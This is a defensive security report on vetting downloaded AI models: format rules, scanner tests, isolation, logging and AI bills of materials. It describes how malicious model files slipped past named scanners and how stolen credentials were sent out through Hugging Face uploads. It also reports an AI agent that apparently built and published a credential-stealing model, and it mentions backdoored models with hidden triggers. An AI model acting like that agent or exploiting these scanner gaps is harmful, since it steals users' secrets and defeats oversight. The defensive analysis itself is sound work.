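"Do not use pickle" is too vague to enforce. It doesn't say whether weights-only loading counts, or what to do about a configuration file that makes a library download code. It also leaves every format that nobody thought to ban. A list of permitted formats is better, because anything unfamiliar then needs a decision. A fuller version of the insurer's safetensors rule might read as follows:

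1. Staff may load model weights only from safetensors or GGUF files. Any other format needs a written exception that names the file's digest, the loading method and an expiry date.
2. The registry's intake software identifies each file by its content, looks inside archives, and rejects weight files with data beyond their listed contents.
3. The rule covers every file in the model's folder. Reviewers delete files that the model doesn't need.
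4. `trust_remote_code` stays off. If a model needs its own code, a named person reviews it, and the registry stores that exact version.
5. A reviewer compares each chat template with the original developer's and approves any difference in writing.
6. Libraries that load models must be recent enough to include fixes for known flaws. In December 2026 this means at least Transformers 5.3.0, Diffusers 0.38.0, Keras 3.11.3 and skops 0.13.0.
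7. The rule applies to files already on the insurer's machines as well as to new downloads.

The content test is needed because file extensions mislead in both directions. The skops attack hid a pickle behind another format's extension. Conversely, Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files that had extensions suggesting pickle but no valid scan result from Hugging Face. Of these, 580 did not need pickle, so a rule based on extensions would have blocked them unnecessarily.

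Exceptions for prohibited formats need to specify a loading method, because the same file can be fairly safe or very dangerous depending on how someone opens it. For example, an exception for a PyTorch file could require weights-only loading. The insurer would also have to search its code and libraries for places that turn this protection off, as flair does.

The rule is most likely to cause arguments over old files. A team may have a scikit-learn model from 2022 that still works but exists only as a pickle and has no owner who remembers how to retrain it. If the insurer's own staff made the file and its digest has not changed since, the risk is low, and an exception is reasonable while someone converts it. A pickle of unknown origin in a shared cache is riskier because nobody knows who might load it next, so the insurer should quarantine it on the day the rule takes effect.

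## Scanning models for malicious content

A model scanner inspects model files for malicious or dangerous content. The insurer might run one on its old pickle files and on every new model it considers. Most scanners are static, meaning they read a file without loading it. Dynamic scanners load the model on an isolated machine and record what it does.

### How static scanners work

A pickle file names most of the functions it will call, so a scanner can extract the names and compare them with a list of dangerous functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and Protect AI's ModelScan work largely this way. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub also shows users the imports in each pickle file (the functions and classes it fetches).

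A typical warning names a "dangerous import" but doesn't explain what the file does with it. For example, attackers use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object, but harmless image recognition models often use it too. Qin and colleagues found 21 files labelled "unsafe" in popular Hugging Face repositories. They inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO that used `getattr`.

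A list of dangerous functions also can't be complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that such a list would have to cover virtually every Python library. Trail of Bits' scanner, Fickling, instead flags any import not on an approved list. This catches unfamiliar attacks but also flags harmless models that use unlisted libraries.

Protect AI's Guardian covers more formats. It checks files against threat definitions, each of which describes a known danger in one format. One definition covers Keras models with Lambda layers, which can contain Python code. Guardian finds only threats that already have a definition, so Protect AI has to keep adding new ones. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes four new detection modules added after the partnership with Hugging Face began in October 2024.

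When JFrog's scanner finds code in a model, it also analyses the code for signs of malicious use, because code in models is often harmless, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog explains.

General antivirus software looks for known malware of any kind. Hugging Face runs one such program, ClamAV, on every file each time a repository changes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. ClamAV might recognise a common Windows virus in a model's folder, but it was not designed to find attacks specific to model formats. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has since announced an updated version that also looks for threats in AI models.

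### A test of Hugging Face's scanners

Digregorio and colleagues used their exploits for the Keras and skops flaws to test the four scanners built into Hugging Face. They uploaded the files undisguised, with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they added Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one, or none.

ClamAV found no issue in any file. PickleScan labelled every file "not a pickle", including one that was a pickle with a different extension. Only Protect AI and JFrog detected anything:

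| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keras exploit, function in place of a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit that turns off safe mode | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras exploit in the older HDF5 format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two skops exploits | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file named `.skops` | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
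| Malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, both Keras formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, both Keras formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Protect AI caught the first exploit after adding threat definitions that covered it. Hugging Face's announcement of those definitions cited this flaw. JFrog still missed the exploit weeks after disclosure. Before disclosure, there would have been no definition to match.

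The scanners did worse on Lambda layers. In the `.keras` format, Protect AI's scanner flagged a harmless layer but missed a malicious one. JFrog's scanner flagged both, and its report on the harmless layer described malicious code that did not exist.

No scanner supported the skops format, although Hugging Face had introduced it as a secure way to share models. For the two skops exploits, Protect AI returned "No issue", JFrog returned "not a model", and Hugging Face displayed "Safe". A user could not tell this "Safe" label from one that followed a real inspection.

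These results describe the scanners in 2025. Hugging Face has since added VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, and the other tools may have improved.

### Combining several scanners

Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns. This rule helped flag two of the Keras exploits, since only Protect AI detected one and only JFrog detected the other. It also led Hugging Face to display "Unsafe" for the harmless Lambda models, which Protect AI had labeled only "Suspicious".

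Suppose one scanner catches 70% of malicious models, another catches 60%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they catch 88%. If each also flags a different 5% of harmless models, the pair flags 10%. In practice, scanners often miss the same files. A third scanner would not have helped with the skops exploits unless it could read the skops format.

Acting only when two scanners agree would have caught one of the six exploits in this test and still flagged both harmless Lambda models. Using the most severe label is the better policy if the insurer has someone with time to investigate the alarms. If the insurer also runs its own scanner, it should expect disagreements with the hub. *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that JFrog's scanner and Hugging Face can each flag models that the other does not.

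### Checking how a file uses a function

Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a pickle scanner that examines what a file does with a suspicious function. DITTO lets the normal loading software find the pickle instructions inside the model file, but takes over before any of them run. It then simulates the instructions and records each risky step without carrying it out.

The full record is often too long to analyse, so DITTO keeps only the risky steps and the steps they depend on. This reduces the average record by about 89%, from 255,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads) to 28,000. DITTO then uses a language model to check whether the steps look like normal model reconstruction. It should pass a file that uses `getattr` to fetch part of an image detector, but flag one that uses the same function to reach a system command.

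In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious model over three runs and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones (0.7%). PickleScan caught every malicious model it could scan, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan flagged 4.9% of the harmless models, missed 8.4% of the malicious ones, and could not scan about a fifth of the collection. DITTO took 4.2 seconds per model, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the others.

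DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The insurer would therefore need to retest DITTO whenever it changed the language model. In seven of the 20 false alarms across the three main runs, the language model's explanation described harmless behaviour but its verdict was "likely malicious", so someone should read the explanation as well as the verdict.

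DITTO handles only pickle, so it would not have helped with the Keras exploits or the two real skops files.

### Running the model and recording what it does

A dynamic scanner looks for the effects of an attack, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack in the model file. A program has to make a request to the operating system, called a system call, whenever it opens a file, contacts another computer or starts another program. The scanner can record these calls while a model loads and runs.

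Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, describe a scanner of this type called MOAT. They reasoned that models built with the same framework should make similar requests. To learn what was normal, they ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then wrote a short list of expected actions for each framework and stage of use. MOAT flags anything else, such as a model contacting a remote server while loading from a local file.

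MOAT detected all 31 exploits it was tested on, including some for a Keras weakness that was not yet public. Another test used models from Hugging Face, excluding about 12% of the files because they needed software missing from the test machine. MOAT flagged 23 of the remaining 77,974, and manual checks confirmed that all 23 were malicious. This is good evidence that MOAT raises few false alarms. It doesn't show how many malicious models MOAT missed, because nobody checked the unflagged ones by hand and the test covered only loading.

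*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and then sending data of a similar size to another computer. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. The repository posed as a Qwen2 model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weight file was only about 10 kB, which a reviewer could have noticed without a scanner.

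ModelAudit, a static scanner for several formats, detected 93% of those 41 models, and PickleScan detected 56%. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the sample contains only models that ModelShield had found. For a fairer check, Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected every model the scanners flagged. Eight of the flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them.

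They also compared the tools on the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected to test PickleBall. The times in the table come from the scan of the hubs.

| Scanner | Type | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged (of 252) | Median seconds per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleScan | Static | 79 | 16 | 0.07 |
| ModelScan | Static | 75 | 16 | 2.3 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 | 91 | 2.5 |
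| Fickling | Static | 2 | 252 | 0.06 |
| DynaHug | Dynamic | 84 | 252 | 3.5 |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 47 | 0 | 12.3 |

DynaHug learns how harmless models normally behave and flags anything different. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) presents it as an alternative to fixed rules. Ali and Case used a version trained on text-generation models. It flagged every file in this more varied collection, so its perfect detection rate means little.

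Results also vary between tests of the same tool. Fickling failed to open many of the files in Ali and Case's test. In the MOAT study, Digregorio and colleagues tested a different version of Fickling on nearly the same collection, and that version missed no malicious models but flagged 96 harmless ones. PickleScan flagged 6.3% of the harmless models in the MOAT study but 28.7% in the DITTO study, which deliberately included models that Hugging Face had failed to scan or had wrongly labelled unsafe. The insurer should therefore try a scanner on models like its own before relying on a published error rate.

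ModelShield's 37 misses are partly due to its definition of "malicious". In 23 cases, the code ran but did nothing that ModelShield counts as harmful, such as printing a message. Another nine files needed a Windows machine or software that was missing. MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious models under the collection's original labels, but none after the researchers relabelled files that did no damage. Defining malicious code by the damage it does makes sense for measuring attacks. But when deciding whether to accept a model file, the insurer should reject one that prints an unexpected message, because whoever put that code there could have made it do something worse.

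A dynamic scanner also detects only what happens during the test. It can miss code that runs only on a particular input or date, and it would probably find nothing unusual in a chat template that instructs the model to give harmful advice. Ali and Case recommend using static and dynamic scanning together, since a static scanner can find code that never runs in the test.

### How many alarms are real

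Malicious models are rare, so even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the insurer finds 20,000 model files on its laptops and servers, and ten are malicious. That is one in 2,000, close to the rate ModelShield found on Hugging Face. The insurer's scanner catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
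| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 200 | 19,790 | 19,990 |
| Total | 209 | 19,791 | 20,000 |

Only nine of the 209 alarms are real, or about one in 23. In general, if *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless files it flags, the share of alarms that are real is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this example, the share of alarms that are real is 0.00045 / (0.00045 + 0.009995), or 4.3%. For about half the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag at most 0.05% of harmless files.

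The real figures can be worse. The four static scanners in Ali and Case's check flagged 565 of the 10,000 models, 557 of them falsely. At half an hour each, investigating the insurer's 209 alarms would take more than 100 hours, and a reviewer who has dismissed the first 50 may not look carefully at the next one.

False alarms are a much smaller problem at intake. If data scientists request 50 models a year, a scanner that flags 1% of harmless files raises a false alarm about once every two years. Even at PickleScan's 28.7%, the reviewer would have about 14 a year to investigate. The insurer can therefore use a sensitive scanner for new requests. For the 20,000 old files, it could first investigate alarms on files of unknown origin, or delete unneeded files before scanning the rest.

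### What a "Safe" label means

In a small survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had shared or loaded models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with built-in scanners.

That comfort is partly justified. In the invented example, one of the 19,791 files that passed is malicious, so passing the scan makes a file about ten times less likely to be malicious. But this holds only if the scanner can read the format and finishes the scan. For the skops exploits, the "Safe" label provided no evidence that the files were safe. A missing label is just as uninformative, because Hugging Face shows no label while a file is waiting for its malware scan or after the scan fails.

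The calculation also holds only if attackers don't adapt to the scanner, and researchers have already evaded current scanners in published work. These scanners also don't test the weights for backdoors.

A pass means only that a particular version of a scanner, on a particular date, found nothing that matched its rules in a particular file. The insurer's approval record should therefore give the scanner's version and the date of the scan, and state whether the scanner supports the file's format. If it doesn't, or if the scan did not finish, the record should read "not scanned". The insurer should scan approved files again when the scanner's rules change, because a file that passed in January may match a threat first described in March.

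## Isolating the loading and running of models

A model that passes every scan may still contain malicious code, so the insurer also has to limit what that code could reach. The principle comes from *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), which describes zero trust as a set of ideas for deciding on each access request separately and granting only the rights it needs, on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised.

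Traditionally, organisations checked users at the edge of the network and then let them reach most of what was inside. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind such a check to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed security is trusted. They want this "implicit trust zone" to be as small as possible, which means moving the checks closer to each database or file store.

Any access a model file gets comes through the program that loads it. Data scientists usually load models under their own accounts, so code in a model runs with their access, even though the login check assessed only the person. Applying zero trust to a model therefore means giving the program that loads it a separate identity with very few rights.

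The joint guidance of March 2026 recommends quarantine only for data, but several of the same agencies gave clearer advice about models two years earlier. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) tells organisations not to run models "right away in the enterprise environment" and to inspect them in a secure development zone first. It also recommends hardened containers or virtual machines, and firewalls that permit only listed connections.

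### The models published on 24 November 2026

The fake Llama model that JFrog found in November 2026 is a good test of these measures because it was designed for the kind of isolated environment many companies already use. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was running in ARTEX, which *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes as an open-source system for automated penetration testing, released in July. ARTEX can direct any language model, and in this case it used GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person behind the fake model.

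Once a user had allowed it to run, the model's code collected environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords. It also took the access token that Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, gives to the programs it runs. It then uploaded the stolen data as a new file to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled, using a write token stored in the code.

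Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and so published its own OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model that searched for the settings of databases and other services a model-serving platform might use. The second model contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any other victim.

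Even if the insurer's data scientist had downloaded one of these models and allowed its code to run, the theft would have succeeded only if the code found something worth stealing and could send it out.

### Quarantine and first loading

The malicious code would not have run in quarantine storage, because nobody loads models there. A reviewer would also have had time to notice that the second model had no weights. But if the reviewer misses this and approves the model, quarantine only postpones the danger.

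Quarantine storage also has to be passive. Many file stores automatically open new files to index or preview them, and an attacker can exploit the software that does this. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began this way, on a machine that processed uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two ways in. According to the security company Elastic, one made the dataset-loading software disclose local files, including secrets from the machine's environment, and the other made it run the intruder's code. The insurer's quarantine store should therefore only copy files and compute their digests, and any other processing should happen on a machine built for running untrusted code.

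That machine can run the model in a container or a virtual machine. Containers on the same computer share one operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is harder for code to escape. The NSA accepts either, but a virtual machine is the better choice for a model from an unknown source, especially one that needs its own code to run.

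Neither would have stopped the November theft by itself, because the malicious code was designed to collect secrets that companies place inside the container, not to escape from it. Kubernetes supplies its access token by default, and many teams pass database passwords to their programs as environment variables. The insurer should turn off the token for test machines and start them without any passwords. With those settings, the code would have collected little more than a description of the machine and its graphics processor. After the test, the insurer should delete the whole environment, since malicious code might have changed something that affects the next model.

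### Blocking outbound connections

Blocking the machine's outbound network access would have stopped the stolen data from leaving. This measure works against most malicious models. The Next Web describes earlier ones that connected to a fixed internet address and gave the attacker control of the machine. A firewall that blocks all unlisted addresses would have prevented that.

But many companies would have Hugging Face on their list, because their software downloads models from it. A firewall that permits connections by site name would then also have allowed the November upload. The company may trust Hugging Face to run its service properly, but anyone can open an account and store stolen files there. The traffic is also encrypted, so an ordinary firewall can detect the site's name but not whether the connection is downloading a model or uploading a password.

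Attackers had already used Hugging Face this way in April. In *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, Satou (2026) analysed a malicious JavaScript package that recorded keystrokes and could upload stolen folders to private Hugging Face datasets. The package received the upload token and the name of the folder to steal from the attacker's server. A firewall that allowed only Hugging Face would have blocked those instructions and so prevented the uploads. The November models are harder to stop because they contained their own token and needed to connect only to Hugging Face.

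ThreatRoundup advises companies to let model-loading servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it. This requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects each request and rejects those that add files to a repository. The insurer would have to block every upload method Hugging Face offers, not just the one used in November. The proxy could also remove any access token from outgoing requests, since uploads need one and public downloads don't.

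If the insurer has a curated registry, the machines that load models are simpler to isolate because they need no connection to Hugging Face. A production server can be just as restricted, because it mostly answers requests from other internal systems and seldom needs to open a connection itself.

### Credentials and production accounts

The damage a stolen password can do depends on what it opens and for how long. Rose and colleagues recommend that organisations grant access for one session at a time, and that access to one resource not automatically give access to another. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends separate accounts for separate services and "just-in-time" access, which a program receives only when it needs it.

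Short-lived credentials would not have prevented the November theft, but they might have made the stolen data useless by the time anyone tried to use it. They offer less protection against an automated attacker. According to Elastic's figures, the agent behind the July intrusion averaged roughly 150 actions an hour. A credential that expires after an hour would give such an agent plenty of time, so limiting what the credential can do matters more than how soon it expires. A token that can only read one model from the registry is of little use to a thief even if it lasts all day.

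Separate production accounts keep a mistake made during testing from affecting production. If the data scientist had loaded the fake Llama model on a development machine, its code could have stolen development credentials, but these would not have given access to the database of customers' letters. Separation would have helped less with the second model, because its code searched for production secrets and could have found them after a single careless deployment. Production servers therefore need tight limits too.

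For the letter-sorting model, the insurer might set these limits:

| | Intake machine | First loading | Production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files within reach | The downloaded repository | One model and some invented letters | The approved model and the letter being sorted |
| Network | Hugging Face, downloads only | None | Incoming requests from the letter system |
| Credentials | Permission to add files to quarantine | None | Permission to read one model, renewed hourly |
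| Can run a model | No | Yes, in a virtual machine that is deleted afterwards | Yes, under an account used for nothing else |

Invented letters are enough to check whether a model loads and whether it behaves suspiciously. Testing its accuracy requires real letters, so the insurer should run that test only after the first loading, with the network still blocked.

### Logging

Logs could have exposed the November theft within minutes, though they would not have stopped it. A letter-sorting model does not need to upload files to Hugging Face or read a Kubernetes token, so a single attempt at either should raise an alarm. The insurer would need the proxy's log to see the upload, and the machine's log to see which program made it and what that program had opened beforehand.

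Malicious code may delete the evidence, so the logs should go straight to a system that the loading machine can't alter. NSA recommends backup storage in which nobody can change existing records, and a way to disconnect a model immediately in a serious incident. Someone then has to revoke every credential the model could have read, even if the logs show no upload, because they may not cover every route by which data could leave.

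The NSA also wants organisations to log a model's inputs and outputs. For the insurer, that would mean keeping a second copy of customers' letters, some of which contain medical details. The insurer could instead record each letter's reference number and chosen category, and look up the letter when an investigation requires it.

### Why isolation is hard in data science

These measures suit a finished model that does one job. Data scientists work differently, so a security team that applies production rules to them will get many requests for exceptions.

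Notebooks are the most common difficulty. A data scientist uses one to explore customer data and try out models, often in the same session, so the untrusted model and the valuable data end up in the same program. The insurer can separate them by running the model on another machine, with the notebook sending it letters and receiving categories back. This works for trying out a model, but not for fine-tuning, because the training program needs both the weights and the letters. For fine-tuning, the insurer can copy in only the letters needed and block network access before loading the model.

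Graphics processors are expensive, so several teams usually share a server. NCSC-NZ warns that the drivers and firmware of such devices give attackers more to exploit. In July 2025, the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to Nvidia's processors. An attacker could exploit it with a malicious container image (the package from which a container starts) to take over the whole server, including other teams' work. Nvidia fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in version 1.17.8. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit a year earlier.

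An attacker could exploit this flaw only by supplying the container image, so a malicious model file inside the insurer's own image could not have exploited it directly. The insurer should therefore build its own images and treat outside images as at least as dangerous as outside models. But the attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models published a version that could break out of a container, so containers on a shared server are a poor place to load a model for the first time. Giving a virtual machine a whole graphics processor is safer, but nobody else can use the processor while it is assigned to that machine. Keeping one older processor for first loading would be a reasonable compromise, since a quick test doesn't need much speed.

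Short-lived credentials are difficult to use for long training jobs. A three-day job with hourly credentials needs about 72 of them, and if one renewal fails, the job may stop and lose hours of work. Teams avoid this by giving the job a permanent credential, often with broad access so that nothing fails halfway through. Renewing credentials automatically and saving copies of the model regularly removes most of the need for a permanent credential. However, malicious code inside the job can use each new credential as it arrives, so here too the insurer has to limit what the credentials can do. For example, a job that reads one dataset and writes to one folder needs permission only for those two actions.

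Many training programs also send progress reports to an online tracking service. An outsider may be able to open an account there, as on Hugging Face. The insurer can run its own tracking server or apply the same upload rules to the service.

Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to use a mix of zero trust and older perimeter defences. For a small security team, the sensible order is to start with the first time a model is loaded and with production, where strict limits cause little inconvenience, and then move on to the notebooks that can reach the most sensitive data.

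### Harmful answers from an isolated model

Isolation controls what a model's code can reach, but the model's answers have to leave the isolated environment to be useful. The Mir2k models that Düzgün found caused harm through their answers. A virtual machine around the model would have made no difference, because the harm happened on whatever computer the user typed the model's command into.

If software acts on the model's answers, the insurer can isolate that software too. A programming assistant should run commands in an environment without passwords or access to other systems, so that a malicious instruction can do little harm. The letter-sorting system can reject any answer that isn't the name of an existing category, which would block commands and keep malicious code from hiding a stolen password in an answer.

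But a backdoored model could still choose the wrong category, for instance by sending every complaint that contains a certain phrase to the folder for advertising. It would read only the letter it was given, make no network connections and leave nothing unusual in the security logs. NCSC-NZ recommends monitoring outputs for anomalies and comparing the answers of several models trained on different data. Comparing answers would reveal a backdoor if only one of the models had it, but it requires training and running the others.

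Checking a sample by hand is cheaper but unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one letter in 10,000 contains the phrase and staff check 200 random letters a week, they will see an affected letter about once a year, and may take it for an ordinary mistake. The insurer would do better to check the letters where an error would do the most harm, such as those in the advertising folder that mention a claim number.

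## Bills of materials for AI systems

If researchers announce that a popular base model contains a backdoor, the insurer has to find out quickly which of its models were built on it. An SBOM of the letter-sorting tool would list PyTorch, Transformers and other code libraries, but it might not mention the model. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the model's name, exact version and digest, the base model it came from, the datasets, the training method, the licence and the known limitations.

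Much of the information in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) may already be in the model card, but that is mostly free text for people to read. An AIBOM puts the same facts into fixed fields, so a program can search hundreds of models at once.

### The two main formats

CycloneDX, maintained by the security foundation OWASP, is a general format for bills of materials. It has covered machine learning since version 1.5, and OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* calls the result an ML-BOM. A model is a component in it, as a code library would be. This is a shortened entry for the insurer's letter-sorting model, with invented names and values:

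```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "letter-sorter",
  "version": "3",
  "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Insurance" },
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-lab/base-7b",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@4c1d..."
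    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
      "datasets": [{ "type": "dataset", "name": "letters-2025" }]
    },
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": ["Not tested on handwriting"]
    }
  }
}
```

After the backdoor announcement, the insurer would search the `ancestors` field. The `purl` (package URL) is a standard identifier that gives the site, the repository and, after the @ sign, the commit, so it identifies one fixed version of the base model.

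OWASP also separates a model's maker from its supplier. In its example, Alibaba Cloud made the model Qwen-7B and Hugging Face supplied it. Each quantized file can have its own entry. The guide also covers tokenizers and prompt templates, so an AIBOM can record a chat template, the file that the Mir2k account used to make its models give harmful instructions.

The other main format, SPDX, belongs to the Linux Foundation. Its AI profile adds fields for models, including training settings, limitations, safety risks and energy use. SPDX describes datasets separately and links them to a model with relationships such as "trained on". It is intended for security uses such as vulnerability management, and also for work involving lawyers, supplier managers and privacy officers.

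### What the G7 agencies and CISA ask for

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an AIBOM, which it calls an "SBOM for AI", on 12 May. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata about the AIBOM | 10 | Author, signature, tool, date |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flows, intended use |
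| Models | 13 | Version, producer, hash, training, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash, provenance, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Robustness, uptime |

These elements are added to an ordinary SBOM. The base model has no separate element and belongs in the "model description", together with the model's capabilities and limitations. Two suppliers could follow the guidelines and still record the base model so differently that no program could search both records reliably. Chat templates have no element either. Datasets, however, have separate elements for their hash, their provenance and any dataset they derive from.

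The guidelines are voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests they could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems but not an AIBOM. The agencies warn that an AIBOM does not provide enough security unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

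CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, helped write the G7 list but has not published a separate one for AI. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, covers all software, including AI. It adds no AI-specific fields and refers readers to the G7 document. It also lets SBOM authors leave out "non-code files", which some suppliers might take to include weights and datasets.

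One of its general rules, that the author should state whether a missing fact is unknown or withheld, would be especially useful for AI. A supplier that doesn't know which data went into a model presents a different risk from one that knows and won't disclose it.

The SBOM for AI Tiger Team, a community group that grew out of CISA's SBOM work, has studied the uses of AIBOMs. Livesay (2025) reported in *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA* that the group had settled on six main uses and that CISA was due to publish the results. *SBOM for AI Tiger Team Advances AI Transparency* (2025) lists them as compliance, vulnerability management, tracking open-source models, third-party risk, intellectual property and reproducibility.

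The group then planned to choose the ten most important fields. Its minutes, *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*, show that by August 2025 publication through CISA had no date and was "awaiting" new leadership. Members broadly agreed to continue the work on fields under an OWASP project instead. By then the group had published reasons to want an AIBOM but had not agreed on which fields it should contain.

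### A study of 97,940 AIBOMs

In July 2026, Erfan and colleagues reported how much of this information a program could collect from Hugging Face. They used only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, partly because generating AIBOMs for the whole site would have taken too long. A free OWASP tool generated a CycloneDX AIBOM from each repository's public information. The models' publishers did not write or check these documents.

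The tool scores each AIBOM out of 100. In each of five categories, it multiplies the share of fields filled by the category's weight, then adds up the results. It deducts 5% if at least five "important" fields are missing, 10% if two or three "critical" ones are, and 20% if four or more critical ones are. The mean score was 54.31, which the category averages roughly reproduce:

| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Points |
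| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Subtotal | 100 | | 57.00 |

The 5% penalty reduces 57.0 to about 54.2. The reported mean is slightly higher, probably because a few models escaped the penalty.

A score of 54 overstates how informative these documents are. Nearly every model received the same 28 points for required fields and metadata, and no model scored below 46.6. The four required fields are the format's name, the format's version, a serial number and the document's version number. The tool can fill in all four without any information about the model.

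The other fields held much less information. About 73% of the AIBOMs gave a licence, 39% named a dataset and 17% mentioned technical limitations. Nearly all had text in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder there. Models that linked to a research paper and named a dataset were better documented in other ways too. Of these, 49% listed limitations, compared with 7% of the models that did neither.

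Seven model card fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every AIBOM. Some publishers describe what their models are for, so the empty fields probably reflect the tool's limits. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction methods may have influenced the results. The study is therefore good evidence of what automatic generation produces today, but weaker evidence of what publishers disclose.

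### Valid documents with little about origin

An AIBOM is formally valid if it has the right structure. The study's checks confirmed that each file was machine-readable and contained the expected parts, but did not test whether the contents were true or useful. Nearly one model in five had no licence, dataset or paper listed in its AIBOM, yet all of these AIBOMs had every required field.

If the tool had processed the fake Privacy Filter, it would have produced a valid AIBOM with a correct serial number and a working link to the repository. It would probably have named Open-OSS as the supplier and copied whatever else the attackers had written. A reviewer could have noticed the wrong account name in the AIBOM, but the hub already showed that name.

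A high score doesn't guarantee a traceable origin either. The study reports no results for a field identifying the base model. A large share of the 269 models with the top score, 68.7, were in the GGUF format, which people mostly use for converted copies of other developers' models. Liu and Tsai's study found that such repositories record little about the conversion.

### Why suppliers and buyers both hold back

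*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the main obstacle is the lack of agreement on the minimum facts every AIBOM must contain. CycloneDX and SPDX define how to record facts but don't settle this minimum. As a result, suppliers don't know what to collect, toolmakers don't know what to build, and buyers struggle to ask for anything specific in a contract.

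They don't think the G7 list solves this, because its elements are optional and some are too open-ended. A supplier could fill in "security controls" with one line or fifty pages. The US government's 2021 list of minimum elements for software bills of materials worked better, in their view, because software companies, security researchers and open-source developers helped write it.

Secrecy is another obstacle because many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets. As a result, these facts are often missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields and have suppliers mark missing entries as unknown or undisclosed. They hope that visible gaps and pressure from buyers will change what companies consider normal to disclose.

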